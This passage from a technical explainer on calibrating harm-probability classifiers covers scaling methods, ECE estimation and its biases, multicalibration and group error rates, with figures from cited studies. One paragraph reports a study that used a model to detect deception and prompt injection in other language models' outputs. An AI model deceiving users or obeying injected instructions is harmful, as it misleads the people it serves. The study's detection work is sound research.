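corrected harm probability = sigmoid( a·z + b ).

Temperature scaling is the special case in which a = 1/T and b = 0. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains, b corrects a tendency to predict the positive class too often or too rarely. The engineer fits a and b by minimizing NLL on the calibration set.

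In the uneven example above, Platt scaling finds a = 0.571 and b = −0.896. The scores become exactly 0.80 and 0.04, so the system reviews the first group and allows the second, which is the policy with the lowest expected loss. An item now needs an original score of about 0.83, rather than 0.5, for its corrected score to reach 0.5. This can change predicted classes, and therefore accuracy, at the 0.5 cut-off, but this triage rule does not use that cut-off. The order of the items stays the same as long as a is positive.

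*Comparative Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Predicting Donor Kidney Discard* (2026) reports a calibration slope (ideally 1) and intercept (ideally 0) for each model. Platt scaling, which includes an intercept, moved the slope of a decision tree from 0.13 to 0.98 and the intercept of a boosted-tree model from 0.54 to −0.17. Temperature scaling, which has no intercept, gave inconsistent results. However, a balanced version of the Brier score got slightly worse for every model after Platt scaling.

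Some corrections add a third parameter. *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026) describes Platt scaling as a special case of beta calibration, which uses

sigmoid( a·ln p − b·ln(1 − p) + c ),

where p is the original score. Near p = 0 the result depends mainly on a and c, and near p = 1 mainly on b and c. This could suit triage, which has one threshold near each end.

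Quadratic scaling adds a term in z². *Structured Matrix Scaling* (Berta and colleagues) shows that this is the right form when the logits of the two classes follow normal distributions with different spreads. Across the paper's 2,184 two-class experiments, quadratic scaling lowered NLL by 0.0181 on average, compared with 0.0154 for Platt scaling of the logits and 0.0142 for temperature scaling. Quadratic scaling was significantly better than all the other methods, while Platt and temperature scaling did not differ significantly. With small calibration sets, all three performed similarly.

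These experiments used tabular data, and only two of the seven model types were neural networks. A quadratic curve also changes direction at some point, so an operator should check that it does not give lower scores to items with higher logits in the range that matters.

### Vector and matrix scaling

Guo and colleagues extended Platt scaling to more than two classes. Matrix scaling replaces the list of logits z with Wz + b, where W is a K-by-K matrix and b is a list of K intercepts. Each corrected logit can depend on all the original ones, which helps if the network confuses two particular classes, for example. Vector scaling keeps only the diagonal of W, so each class has its own multiplier and intercept. With 100 classes, temperature scaling has 1 parameter, vector scaling has 200 and matrix scaling has 10,100.

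Both methods can change the predicted class. Mattei and Loureiro prove that the same is true of any correction of the form Wz + b that is more flexible than temperature scaling. If a correction of this form never changes which logit is largest, W can only multiply all logits by one positive number and add a shared amount to each. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax output, so only the multiplier, 1/T, has an effect. A more flexible correction that keeps all predicted classes must therefore be nonlinear.

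### Histogram binning and isotonic regression

Histogram binning divides the calibration items into bins by score and replaces every score in a bin with the share of that bin's items that are harmful. Because it does not use a formula for the shape of the correction, it can correct an irregular pattern of errors, but it gives all items in a bin the same score and so loses their order.

The method also needs many harmful items. A calibration set of 10,000 items at 1% prevalence contains only 100. If a bin of 1,000 low-scoring items contains no harmful ones, the method assigns a harm probability of exactly 0 to every future item in that bin, and a single harmful item there would make the NLL infinite.

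Isotonic regression sets its bins from the data so that the corrected score never falls as the original score rises. Suppose six items, sorted by rising score, have the labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. The third and fourth labels are in the wrong order, so the method pools those two items and gives each a score of 0.5. The corrected scores are 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. The method can fit any rising curve, but with little data it also fits noise in the sample. In the kidney comparison, its calibration slopes were between 0.51 and 0.83, a sign of overfitting on a small validation set, according to the study. In the 2,184 two-class experiments, it lowered the Brier score but raised NLL by 0.0909 on average, because it sometimes assigned a probability of zero to the true class.

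### Input-dependent temperatures

All the corrections so far treat two items with the same logits identically. An input-dependent temperature can differ between them, because a small additional network computes a separate T for each item. Mattei and Loureiro list several studies that have tried this, the first in 2020.

No single temperature could correct the scores in the earlier example, where posts in two languages all score 0.04 but have harm rates of 1% and 7%. The correct temperature is about 0.69 for the common language and about 1.23 for the rarer one. With separate temperatures, the system would review the posts in the rarer language, as it should.

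Every temperature is positive, so an item's predicted class still cannot change and a binary score of 0.5 stays at 0.5. But the order of the items can change even with two classes. For example, an item with a logit of 3 and a temperature of 3 ranks below one with a logit of 2 and a temperature of 1. The extra network also has many more parameters to fit, and it can learn a separate correction for the rarer language only if the calibration set has enough labelled posts in that language.

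In the table below, K is again the number of classes.

| Correction | Fitted parameters | Need for labelled data | Can it change the predicted class? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | Low, but the set must contain errors | No |
| Platt scaling (two classes) | 2 | Low | Yes |
| Vector scaling | 2K | Moderate, grows with K | Yes |
| Matrix scaling | K² + K | High without regularization | Yes |
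| Histogram binning | One per bin | Enough positive items in each bin | Yes |
| Isotonic regression | As many levels as the data produce | High | Yes |
| Input-dependent temperature | The weights of a small network | High, in every relevant group | No |

### Results from 2017 to 2026

Guo and colleagues wrote in 2017 that they knew of no earlier use of a temperature to calibrate a model's probabilities, although Cox's 1958 test had used the same parameter. The 2017 experiments are the reason that temperature scaling became the standard method for neural networks. They covered 19 combinations of network and dataset, and these three show the range of results, measured by ECE:

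| Dataset and network | Uncorrected | Temperature | Vector | Matrix | Histogram | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 images, ResNet-110 | 16.53% | 1.26% | 1.32% | 25.49% | 2.66% | 4.99% |
| Reuters news articles, averaging network | 0.85% | 0.91% | 0.66% | 1.58% | 1.75% | 1.15% |
| Film reviews with two classes, TreeLSTM | 6.63% | 1.84% | 1.84% | 1.84% | 1.93% | 1.65% |

On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling removed more than nine tenths of the ResNet's calibration error with a single parameter. Vector scaling did almost as well, and its fitted multipliers were nearly identical across classes. Guo and colleagues concluded that miscalibration in networks is "intrinsically low dimensional". Matrix scaling, which fit 10,100 parameters to 5,000 calibration images, made calibration worse than no correction. It also raised the classification error from 27.83% to 38.77%, while histogram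 binning raised it from the same baseline to 34.78%.

Temperature scaling had the lowest ECE in 10 of the 15 image experiments but in none of the four text experiments. It made ECE slightly worse on the Reuters articles, where the classifier was already well calibrated. Guo and colleagues suggest that the data split or the choice of bins may have affected that measurement. The film-review dataset, where isotonic regression did best, is the only one that sorts text into two classes, as the triage example does.

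Newer results show that matrix scaling failed in 2017 because it lacked regularization. *Structured Matrix Scaling* applies temperature scaling first, then fits a matrix with penalties on each departure from the temperature-scaled result. The penalties weaken as the calibration set grows and strengthen with the number of parameters, so the method stays close to temperature scaling when data are scarce.

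Across 1,365 experiments on tabular data with more than two classes, Berta and colleagues found that regularized matrix scaling lowered NLL by 0.0210 on average, compared with 0.0148 for temperature scaling. Matrix scaling without the penalties raised NLL by 0.0642. For the ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100, regularized matrix scaling lowered NLL by 0.608, only slightly more than the 0.602 from temperature scaling. The difference was larger for the older LeNet, where regularized matrix scaling lowered NLL by 0.273 and temperature scaling by 0.134. A single temperature thus seems to correct most of the error in some deep networks, but not in all classifiers.

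*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison so far, a benchmark of nearly 2,000 experiments. It ranks corrections by their improvement in proper scores rather than by ECE, so a method that improves calibration by discarding useful distinctions between items does not get full credit. Smooth corrections did better than binning, and methods designed for calibration did better than general-purpose machine-learning models. Of the 1,159 experiments with two classes, 1,146 used tabular data and 13 used images, so the ranking is more informative for fraud or patient records than for guard models, which classify text.

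## How is expected calibration error measured?

Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces a reliability diagram to one number. It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighted by the number of predictions in each:

ECE = sum over all bins m of (n_m / n) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|,

where n_m is the number of predictions in bin m and n is the total. The maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest gap in any bin:

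MCE = maximum over all bins m of |accuracy_m − confidence_m|.

Guo and colleagues suggest maximum calibration error (MCE) for high-risk applications, where the worst case may matter more than the average. But MCE doesn't weight bins by size, so a bin with only a handful of predictions can determine it.

Suppose a classifier makes 1,000 predictions at three levels of confidence:

| Predictions | Confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Share of total | Contribution to ECE |
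|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.6 | 0.060 |
| 300 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.015 |
| 100 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

ECE is 0.075 and MCE is 0.10. Because no bin is underconfident, ECE here equals average confidence (0.85) minus overall accuracy (0.775). If the middle bin had an accuracy of 0.80 instead of 0.70, ECE would still be 0.075, but average confidence would exceed overall accuracy by only 0.045. ECE does not show whether a classifier is overconfident or underconfident.

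### The choices behind a reported figure

Guo and colleagues compute ECE from confidence. For triage, the analyst should instead use harm probability and compare it with the share of harmful items in each bin. Posocco and Bonnefoy (2021), in *Estimating Expected Calibration Errors*, call this class-specific ECE. The two versions can differ, as in the earlier example of 2,000 items scored either 0.04 or 0.96, where the ECE of confidence is 0 and the ECE of harm probability is 0.04.

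The analyst must also choose the bins. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, describe 15 bins of equal width as the most popular choice. The main alternative is equal-mass bins, which each hold the same number of predictions.

Neither equal-width nor equal-mass bins suit the triage example well. Ten equal-width bins would probably put nearly all the items in the first bin. Ten equal-mass bins divide the low scores more finely, but if 100 of 10,000 items are harmful, the top bin holds 1,000 items, at least 900 of them benign. A reasonably good classifier's top bin would therefore mix items above the 0.90 threshold with many far below it. An operator could instead place bin edges at 0.05 and 0.90, with further edges between and around them, before looking at the labels.

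Some researchers square the gaps before averaging them, which gives large gaps more weight. In the example above, the average squared gap is 0.00675, and its square root is 0.082. Roelofs and colleagues take the root, but *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) does not. The same 1,000 predictions can therefore have a reported calibration error of 0.075, 0.082 or 0.007.

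### Why small samples inflate ECE

Even a perfectly calibrated classifier has a positive ECE on a finite test set. Suppose a bin holds 20 items with a score of 0.8, and 80% of all such items are positive. The bin might still contain 14 or 18 positives rather than 16. ECE takes the absolute value of each bin's gap, so errors in opposite directions do not cancel.

The expected gap for a calibrated bin of n_m items with score s is about

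0.8 × √( s(1 − s) / n_m ),

where 0.8 is the average absolute size of a standard normal variable. For 20 items at a score of 0.8, the expected gap is about 0.07, and for 2,000 items it is about 0.007. Reducing the noise by a factor of 10 takes 100 times as many items.

Sampling noise alone would give a perfectly calibrated classifier with the same confidence levels as in the 1,000-prediction example an average ECE of about 0.014. The measured 0.075 is far above that, so noise cannot explain it. With only 100 predictions, the average would be about 0.045, and a measured 0.075 would be much weaker evidence of miscalibration.

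With more bins, each bin holds fewer items, so its observed frequency is noisier. In the extreme case, every item has its own bin, and the observed frequency in each bin is either 0 or 1. A calibrated classifier that scores items near 0.8 would then have an ECE of about 0.32.

Binning can also make ECE too low, because items that score too high can cancel items that score too low in the same bin, however large the sample. A reported ECE can therefore be above or below the true calibration error, which is the average gap when each exact score is considered separately. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) mentions both problems when it defines the binned estimator.

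### How large is the bias?

Measuring the bias of ECE requires a classifier whose true calibration error is known. Roelofs and colleagues built such classifiers from the outputs of ten real networks, covering four designs and three image datasets. For each network, they fitted smooth curves to the distribution of confidence and to accuracy at each confidence level. These two curves define an artificial classifier whose true error can be calculated. They drew 1,000 artificial test sets at each sample size and compared the average estimate with the true error.

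The standard estimator, with 15 equal-width bins, was clearly biased, most of all for perfectly calibrated classifiers. So the better temperature scaling works, the larger the share of the remaining ECE that may be noise.

Equal-mass bins consistently gave less biased estimates of calibration error than equal-width bins. Image classifiers make most of their predictions with high confidence, so equal-width bins put most predictions in the top bin and leave too few in the lower bins for reliable estimates. The difference was smaller on ImageNet, where confidence was less concentrated.

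Roelofs and colleagues also proposed ECE_SWEEP, a method that chooses the number of bins. It starts with two equal-mass bins and keeps adding bins as long as observed accuracy never falls from one bin to the next. The method assumes that higher confidence goes with higher accuracy, so any fall is noise. On the artificial classifiers modelled on real networks, its average absolute bias was about 31% lower than that of a debiased estimator, which subtracts an estimate of the noise. The debiased estimator was better on perfectly calibrated classifiers.

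The choice of estimator affected which correction looked best. For each of the ten networks, Roelofs and colleagues used estimates of calibration error to choose between histogram binning, isotonic regression and temperature scaling. Using the standard ECE led to the same choice as using their best estimate of the true error for three networks, while using ECE_SWEEP did for seven. They note that this bias may have affected the conclusions of earlier studies, including that of Guo and colleagues.

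A separate simulation measured how often an estimator would miss real miscalibration when its false-alarm rate for perfectly calibrated classifiers was set at 5%. Detecting a true error of 2% took more than 10,000 predictions. With fewer than 500 predictions, the error had to exceed 10% before either the standard ECE or ECE_SWEEP could detect it reliably.

All these results use squared gaps, and the ten networks are image classifiers assessed on confidence. Harm probabilities at 1% prevalence would probably be even more concentrated at one end of the scale, which favours equal-mass bins for measuring the overall average, but the exact sample sizes may not apply to triage.

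### Can the choice of bins change the verdict?

Changing the number of bins can change which of two classifiers has the lower ECE. Suppose classifier A makes the 1,000 predictions in the table above. Classifier B makes 500 predictions with confidence 0.82 and accuracy 0.92, and 500 with confidence 0.88 and accuracy 0.78. With ten equal-width bins, all of B's predictions fall in one bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.85, so B has an ECE of 0 and A has 0.075. With twenty bins, B's two groups fall in different bins and its ECE rises to 0.10, while A's stays at 0.075.

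Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics of Calibration for Probabilistic Predictions*, argue that this freedom "enables the analyst to fudge results", whether or not the analyst means to. They consider this a particular problem for regulators who want a universal standard.

An experiment with an 18-layer ResNet on ImageNet shows how the number of bins can affect measured calibration error. For each of five classes, with about 1,300 images per class, the error varied enormously with the number of bins. For all 1.28 million images together, it was fairly stable between 8 and 1,024 bins. The experiment's binned measures weight each bin by its width rather than by the number of items in it, so sparse bins have more influence than in ordinary ECE. The exact figures therefore don't apply to ordinary ECE, although it has the same trade-off between noise and resolution.

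There is some theory on the best number of bins. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, proved that, for a two-class problem with B equal-width bins and n test items, the expected difference between ECE and the true calibration error is at most

(1 + L)/B + √( 2B ln 2 / n ).

L limits how quickly the real frequency can change as the score rises, and is 1 for a perfectly calibrated classifier. The first term is the error from grouping different scores together, and the second is sampling noise. The sum is smallest when B is proportional to the cube root of n, so with eight times as many items, the best number of bins about doubles and the bound halves.

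With 10,000 items and L = 1, the formula gives about 49 bins and a bound of 0.12. This bound is larger than many reported ECEs, so the result is more useful as a guide to how the number of bins should grow with the number of items than as a margin of error.

A common rule sets the number of bins to the square root of the sample size. Posocco and Bonnefoy tested this rule on 540 simulated score distributions with 30 to 500 test items. They found that it adds bins slightly too quickly as the sample grows, which fits the cube-root result. They also found large errors for every estimator on the smallest test sets and advised against measuring calibration with so few items.

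### Corrected and smoothed estimators

Debiased estimators still use bins but subtract the gap that noise alone would produce. The correction is simplest for squared gaps. If 14 of 20 items scored 0.8 are positive, the squared gap is (0.7 − 0.8)² = 0.010, and the estimated contribution from noise is 0.7 × 0.3 / 19 = 0.011. Subtracting the noise leaves about −0.001, so these items provide no evidence of miscalibration.

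Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, found that when an estimate only has to be right to within a constant factor, the debiased estimator's error is roughly proportional to √B/n, compared with B/n for the ordinary one, where B is the number of bins and n the number of samples. Debiasing corrects for noise but not for opposite errors that cancel within a bin. A debiased estimate can also be negative, which is awkward to report, but setting negative values to zero brings back some of the upward bias.

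Kernel estimators replace bins with a moving average in which items with similar scores count most. This avoids sudden changes at bin edges, but the analyst must choose a bandwidth, which determines how wide a range of scores influences each average. A bandwidth that is too wide hides real variation and one that is too narrow leaves noise, much as too few or too many bins would.

Tests of kernel estimators have produced conflicting results. Posocco and Bonnefoy found that one kernel estimator was the best choice for measuring confidence calibration at almost every sample size they tried. Roelofs and colleagues found that another was much more biased than the binned estimators on their realistic simulations, although it did best on perfectly calibrated classifiers. The two studies used different kernels, bandwidths and data. Posocco and Bonnefoy also note that their bandwidth rule works poorly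 when scores are concentrated near 0 and 1, as they usually are in triage.

Smooth ECE, which Błasiok and Nakkiran introduced, chooses its smoothing bandwidth automatically and produces a reliability diagram as well as a number. Berta, Braun and colleagues explain in *V-ECE* (2026) that smooth ECE measures a smoothed quantity rather than ECE itself. A smooth ECE of 0.03 is therefore not directly comparable to a binned ECE of 0.03.

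### Cumulative differences

Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues recommend a measure that needs neither bins nor a bandwidth. The analyst sorts the n items from lowest to highest score and keeps a running total of the differences between outcomes and scores:

C_k = (1/n) × sum over the first k items of (outcome − score).

The running total stays close to zero when the classifier is well calibrated. It falls steadily over a stretch of scores where the classifier is overconfident, and the slope shows the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy. The summary measure is the running total's highest value minus its lowest, including the starting value of zero.

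In the 1,000-prediction example, the running total stays near zero for the 100 items at 0.55, falls by 0.015 over the 300 at 0.75, and falls by another 0.060 over the 600 at 0.95. The range is therefore about 0.075, compared with an expected range of about 0.017 for a perfectly calibrated classifier with these scores. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues also show how to calculate p-values, so an analyst can test whether the departure from calibration is larger than chance would explain.

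The range equals the largest total error over any continuous stretch of scores, so it can be smaller than ECE when a classifier is overconfident in one region and underconfident in another. If the middle group in the example had an accuracy of 0.80, the range would fall to about 0.060 while ECE stayed at 0.075. Reading slopes rather than heights also takes some practice.

### Estimators from 2026

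Berta and colleagues reduce the upward bias by testing a correction on items that were not used to fit it. Their estimator, V-ECE, divides the test set into five parts. It fits a recalibration function to four of them and uses it to predict whether each score in the fifth is too high or too low. An item contributes (outcome − score) if the function raises its score, and (score − outcome) if the function lowers it. V-ECE repeats this with each part held out once, then averages the contributions to get the estimate.

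If a function correctly lowers the scores of the 600 items with confidence 0.95 and accuracy 0.85, their average contribution is 0.10, the true gap. If the classifier is perfectly calibrated, the contributions average about zero whichever way the function moves the scores. Moving scores in the wrong direction can only reduce the expected estimate, so the estimate does not exceed the true error on average.

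One study compared 17 estimators of calibration error on 176 two-class classifiers for tabular data. It replaced the real labels with labels drawn from known probabilities, so the true calibration error was known. The median true error was only 0.012. Most estimators that used the same items for fitting and measurement overestimated the error in 69% to 98% of runs, while versions of V-ECE overestimated it in 13% to 34%.

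Ordinary ECE with 15 equal-mass bins still statistically tied with the default V-ECE in overall accuracy in this comparison. Only a version of V-ECE based on beta calibration was significantly more accurate than the default. V-ECE's developers ran the benchmark themselves, and the benchmark's known probabilities came from another model, so an independent test on text classifiers would be useful.

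Chatterjee and Barber's rankECE instead sorts the items by score, multiplies each item's error (outcome − score) by the next item's, and averages the products. In a calibrated classifier, neighbouring errors are unrelated, so the products average zero. If both scores are 0.10 too high, the products average 0.01, the square of the gap. The method has no settings to choose and does not overestimate the squared calibration error on average.

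No estimator can be accurate for every possible classifier, however many test items are available, a result that Chatterjee and Barber make precise. This is because the real frequency could jump between 0 and 1 at extremely close scores. Such a classifier would look calibrated in any sample too small to contain repeated scores. Every estimator therefore relies on the frequency changing fairly smoothly with the score, which is plausible for most neural classifiers.

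### Measures that cannot be gamed

A forecaster can often get a lower ECE by withholding information. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, give an example in which the true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. A forecaster who states every true probability has a measured ECE of at least 1/3 when each distinct score is its own bin, because each score occurs only once. A forecaster who always says 0.5 has only a small measured ECE, due to sampling error, which shrinks as the sample grows.

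Binning reduces this effect but does not eliminate it. True probabilities spread over several bins, each with its own noise, whereas a constant forecast puts every item in one large bin. In the triage example, the uninformative constant score of 0.01 could have a lower measured ECE than the true harm probabilities. A developer who selects models by ECE alone may unintentionally favour uninformative classifiers.

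A measure is truthful if stating the true probabilities gives the lowest expected error. Hartline and colleagues' averaged two-bin error has this property. It divides the items into two bins, those with scores below a boundary between 0 and 1 and those with scores above it. It adds up the differences between scores and outcomes in each bin, squares each total, and divides the sum of the two squares by n², where n is the number of items. The final error is the average of this result over all possible boundaries.

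The expected value of the two-bin error is the forecaster's true error plus a constant amount of noise, which depends only on the real probabilities and not on how the forecaster groups the items. The forecaster can therefore lower this expected value only by reducing the true error. Ordinary squared ECE divides by the size of each bin, so putting items into fewer, larger bins reduces the noise.

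For the 1,000 predictions above, the averaged two-bin error is 0.0053, of which noise accounts for about 0.0002. The square root of the error is 0.073. The measure is quick to compute but harder to interpret than an average gap in percentage points. Hartline and colleagues also show how to make squared ECE truthful by using equal-mass bins, and practitioners may find that version easier to adopt.

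A calibration measure can be truthful but still unsuitable for judging decisions. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) treats these as separate requirements and gives an example of a measure that meets only the first.

### Why ECE remains in use

ECE is easy to compute and explain, and it corresponds directly to the reliability diagram. An ECE of 0.075 means stated probabilities differ from observed frequencies by 7.5 percentage points on average, measured bin by bin. Reporting it also allows comparison with earlier work. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which tests language models as forecasters, uses ordinary ECE with ten bins. Some newer work changes the bins. For example, *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses ECE_SWEEP.

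The critics' objections matter most for small differences and small test sets. Noise and bin choice together could not plausibly explain the more than tenfold reduction in ECE that temperature scaling achieved for the ResNet on CIFAR-100, but they could easily explain the slight increase on the Reuters articles.

### What a usable report states

A paper that reports an ECE should also state the number of test items and, for triage, the number of harmful ones. At 1% prevalence, even a large random test set may contain too few harmful items to judge calibration at high scores. The paper should also state whether the ECE uses confidence or harm probability, the number and type of bins, and whether the gaps are absolute or squared.

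An ECE estimate also needs a confidence interval. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (2024) constructs one without resampling, using a debiased estimate of squared ECE and an adjustment for estimates close to zero. The more familiar bootstrap, which recalculates ECE on random resamples of the test set, needs care because resampling adds noise that tends to push ordinary ECE up further.

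A simple additional check is to draw artificial labels from the scores many times and calculate ECE each time. This gives the ECE values a perfectly calibrated classifier would get with the same scores, sample size and bins. In the 1,000-prediction example, these values average about 0.014 and rarely exceed 0.03.

The report should include a reliability diagram with the number of items in each bin and enough detail around the thresholds. If the harm rate near a score of 0.05 is about 5%, estimating it to within one percentage point, at two standard errors, takes about 1,900 labelled items with scores close to 0.05. Near 0.90, estimating the rate to within two percentage points takes about 900. Random traffic may contain few items in these ranges, so the operator may have to label extra ones there. If so, the overall ECE should weight each range by its real share of traffic.

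## What can a low expected calibration error hide?

Expected calibration error (ECE) is an average, so it can be close to zero even when the classifier makes serious mistakes on a few items, or when errors in one group offset errors in another. Sampling noise and the choice of bins also limit ECE, but this problem would remain even with unlimited labelled items and an exact measurement of the true calibration error.

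### Rare errors

Take 10,000 items. The classifier gives 9,900 of them a harm probability of 0.005, and 0.5% of those items are indeed harmful. It gives the remaining 100 a harm probability of 0.95, but only 50 of them are harmful. Only the high-scoring items add to ECE:

ECE = 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × |0.50 − 0.95| = 0.0045.

The system blocks all 100 high-scoring items because their score of 0.95 is above the 0.90 threshold, and half of those blocks are wrong. The wrong blocks cause a loss of 500 units, five times the loss from sending the same 100 items to reviewers.

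ECE weights each gap by the number of items, not by its effect on decisions. If 1,000 of the 10,000 items scored 0.30 and 60% of them were harmful, the gap would add 0.03 to ECE, but the system would rightly review those items anyway. A much smaller gap can change the decision when the score is close to a threshold. Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, consider a doctor who should treat patients whose risk is above 0.05. If a patient's predicted risk is 0.04 but the true risk is just above 0.05, the doctor wrongly withholds treatment.

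ECE is also a poor predictor of whether tuning a decision threshold will help. *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail* (2026) compared ECE with the gain from tuning on 45 imbalanced classification tasks. If tuning works by compensating for miscalibrated scores, models with a higher ECE should gain more from it. The correlation between ECE and the gain was −0.09 with equal-width bins and −0.06 with a second binning scheme. The neural network had by far the largest calibration error and gained the least. The study measured gains in F1, which combines the share of flagged items that are truly positive with the share of positives that are flagged, so the result might differ for a system that weights errors by their consequences.

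A small ECE is especially easy to achieve when the positive class is rare. *TCE* (2023) proposes a calibration measure based on statistical tests and compares five models on a severely imbalanced dataset of web pages. Several models had ECE values small enough to suggest good calibration, but none was well calibrated by the test-based measure.

In the 10,000-item example, a reliability diagram with separate bins around 0.05 and above 0.90 would show the error. Proper scores also reflect it. Changing the 100 scores from 0.95 to 0.50 would lower the Brier score from 0.0095 to 0.0074 and the negative log-likelihood (NLL) from 0.046 to 0.038, each by roughly a fifth.

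The false-alarm rate would look harmless because the system blocks only 50 of about 9,900 benign items, but the share of blocks that are wrong is more informative here. The system also misses about half of all harmful items. They are among the 9,900 items with a score of 0.005, which the system allows even though that score is perfectly calibrated. NLL is no substitute for the miss rate, since *Safety-Flag* (2026) found that the moderation model with the lowest ECE and NLL missed the most harmful items.

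### Opposite errors in different groups

Suppose a classifier makes every prediction with confidence 0.9. Half of the items come from a group in which its accuracy is 1.0, and the other half from a group in which it is 0.8. Overall accuracy is 0.9, so ECE is zero, although the confidence is wrong by ten percentage points in each group.

If these are all predictions of harm, they lie exactly on the upper threshold, where blocking and reviewing each have an average loss of 1 unit per item. Blocking the items that are always harmful and reviewing the others would halve that loss, but a threshold can't separate the two groups because their scores are identical.

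*Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) uses the term "grouping loss" for the part of the refinement loss that a better model could remove. In this example, the Brier score splits into a calibration loss of 0, a grouping loss of 0.01 and an irreducible loss of 0.08.

The grouping loss is hard to measure because nobody knows each item's true probability, so Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound. They take items with similar scores, divide them into regions by their other features, and compare the frequency of positives between regions. Items with a score of 0.7 might be positive 60% of the time in one region and 80% in another. They also subtract the differences that arise only because a bin contains several scores. They found grouping loss in pretrained image and language models, notably when the test data differed from the training data.

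Errors also cancelled in a test of Jev, a commercial model that answers questions about a text with probabilities. *Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng et al., 2026) used it to detect failures such as deception and prompt injection in the outputs of other language models. ECE was 0.047 with all benchmarks pooled, but the median within a single benchmark was 0.168. Because the samples were small, even a perfectly calibrated model would have had 0.074. Within a typical benchmark, Jev ranked items well, but its average probability differed from the actual failure rate by 0.125. Most of the benchmark labels came from automated scorers that nobody had checked against human judgments, but label quality does not explain the whole gap, because ECE was also higher than chance would explain on six of the eight benchmarks with validated labels.

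The simplest check is a table that compares the average score with the observed harm rate for each group and each range of scores. The score ranges are needed because a group's overall average can match its harm rate even if its scores are too high in some ranges and too low in others. In *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026), the reliability curve for ordinary comments was close to the diagonal, but the curves for comments that mention identity groups deviated substantially from it.

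The same work shows why the extremes of the score range need attention. Two training methods meant to improve fairness gave 1.5% to 4.3% of harmless identity-related comments a toxicity probability above 0.99, while ordinary training gave none of them a score that high. The ranking measure used to assess fairness improved similarly under both methods and did not reveal the problem. A system that automatically removes high-scoring comments would have removed these harmless ones.

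### Multicalibration

A table of groups can reveal errors only in the groups that the analyst has listed. Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires a classifier to be calibrated on every group in a large collection at once, and the groups may overlap. For every group G and every range of scores I, it requires that

| average over all items of [in G] × [score in I] × (outcome − score) | ≤ a small tolerance,

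where each square bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't.

A basic algorithm searches for a group and score range where the average outcome differs from the average score. It shifts the scores there by that difference, then searches again. If the difference is δ and the affected items make up a share w of the traffic, each shift lowers the Brier score by wδ². The Brier score cannot fall below zero, so the search must end after a limited number of corrections if each has to lower the score by some minimum amount. In the earlier example of posts in two languages that all score 0.04, the algorithm would lower the scores in the common language to 0.01 and raise those in the rarer one to 0.07.

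Engineers rarely know every group that matters, and checking thousands of groups one by one is slow. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a method developed at Meta that needs only a list of features, such as language and country. The method uses boosted decision trees, a sequence of small trees that each reduce the errors left by earlier ones. The trees take the features and the original classifier's score as inputs, so one branch might contain posts in a given language with scores between 0.03 and 0.05. If the outcomes in that branch don't match the scores, the tree adjusts the logits of those posts.

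These adjustments can create new errors, because items that move to a new score join others already there. MCGrad therefore repeats the process with the corrected scores as input, and it ran for 20 to 35 rounds on four of the largest benchmark datasets. After each round it also multiplies all logits by a single fitted constant, which is equivalent to temperature scaling. It stops when the loss on held-out items no longer falls. If the first round does not help, it leaves the original classifier unchanged.

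MCGrad also limits how small a branch can be. The sum of p(1 − p) over the items in a branch, where p is the current score, must be at least 20. This takes about 520 items at a score of 0.04 and about 2,000 at 0.01. In both cases, the scores imply about 20 harmful items in the branch. MCGrad may therefore leave the error in a small group with a low harm rate uncorrected.

On 11 public tabular datasets, MCGrad reduced the measured multicalibration error by 56% on average. Isotonic regression reduced it by only 10%, although it gave the best calibration for the population as a whole. When Tax and colleagues measured only groups that fairness researchers had defined in advance, MCGrad's average reduction was 54%, slightly better than the 51% for a method that was given the group definitions.

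Tax and colleagues report that Meta uses MCGrad in hundreds of production models. In live tests on 27 models that already used Platt scaling, replacing it with MCGrad gave significantly better results on 24. In a separate evaluation of 120 models, ECE improved for 86% but rose by at least 7.6% in the worst tenth. They examined some of the failures and attributed most of those to mistakes in how engineers had set up the training and test data. All of these figures come from Meta, which developed MCGrad.

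Rothblum and Yona point out that multicalibration prevents cases where a group would be better off if decision-makers ignored the classifier and treated everyone in the group alike.

### Calibration by group and equal error rates

A classifier can be calibrated in every group and still make very different kinds of errors in each. Suppose it gives only two scores, 0.01 and 0.50, and both are correct in each of two languages. The system allows items with the lower score and reviews those with the higher one:

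| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Items with score 0.01 | 900, of which 9 harmful | 600, of which 6 harmful |
| Items with score 0.50 | 100, of which 50 harmful | 400, of which 200 harmful |
| Prevalence | 5.9% | 20.6% |
| Miss rate | 15% | 3% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 25% |

ECE is zero in both languages, but benign posts in language B are about five times as likely to go to review as benign posts in language A, and harmful posts in language A are about five times as likely to get through as harmful posts in language B.

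The difference follows from simple arithmetic. Let π be a group's prevalence, m its miss rate, and v the share of its flagged items that are truly harmful. Then

false-alarm rate = π/(1 − π) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m).

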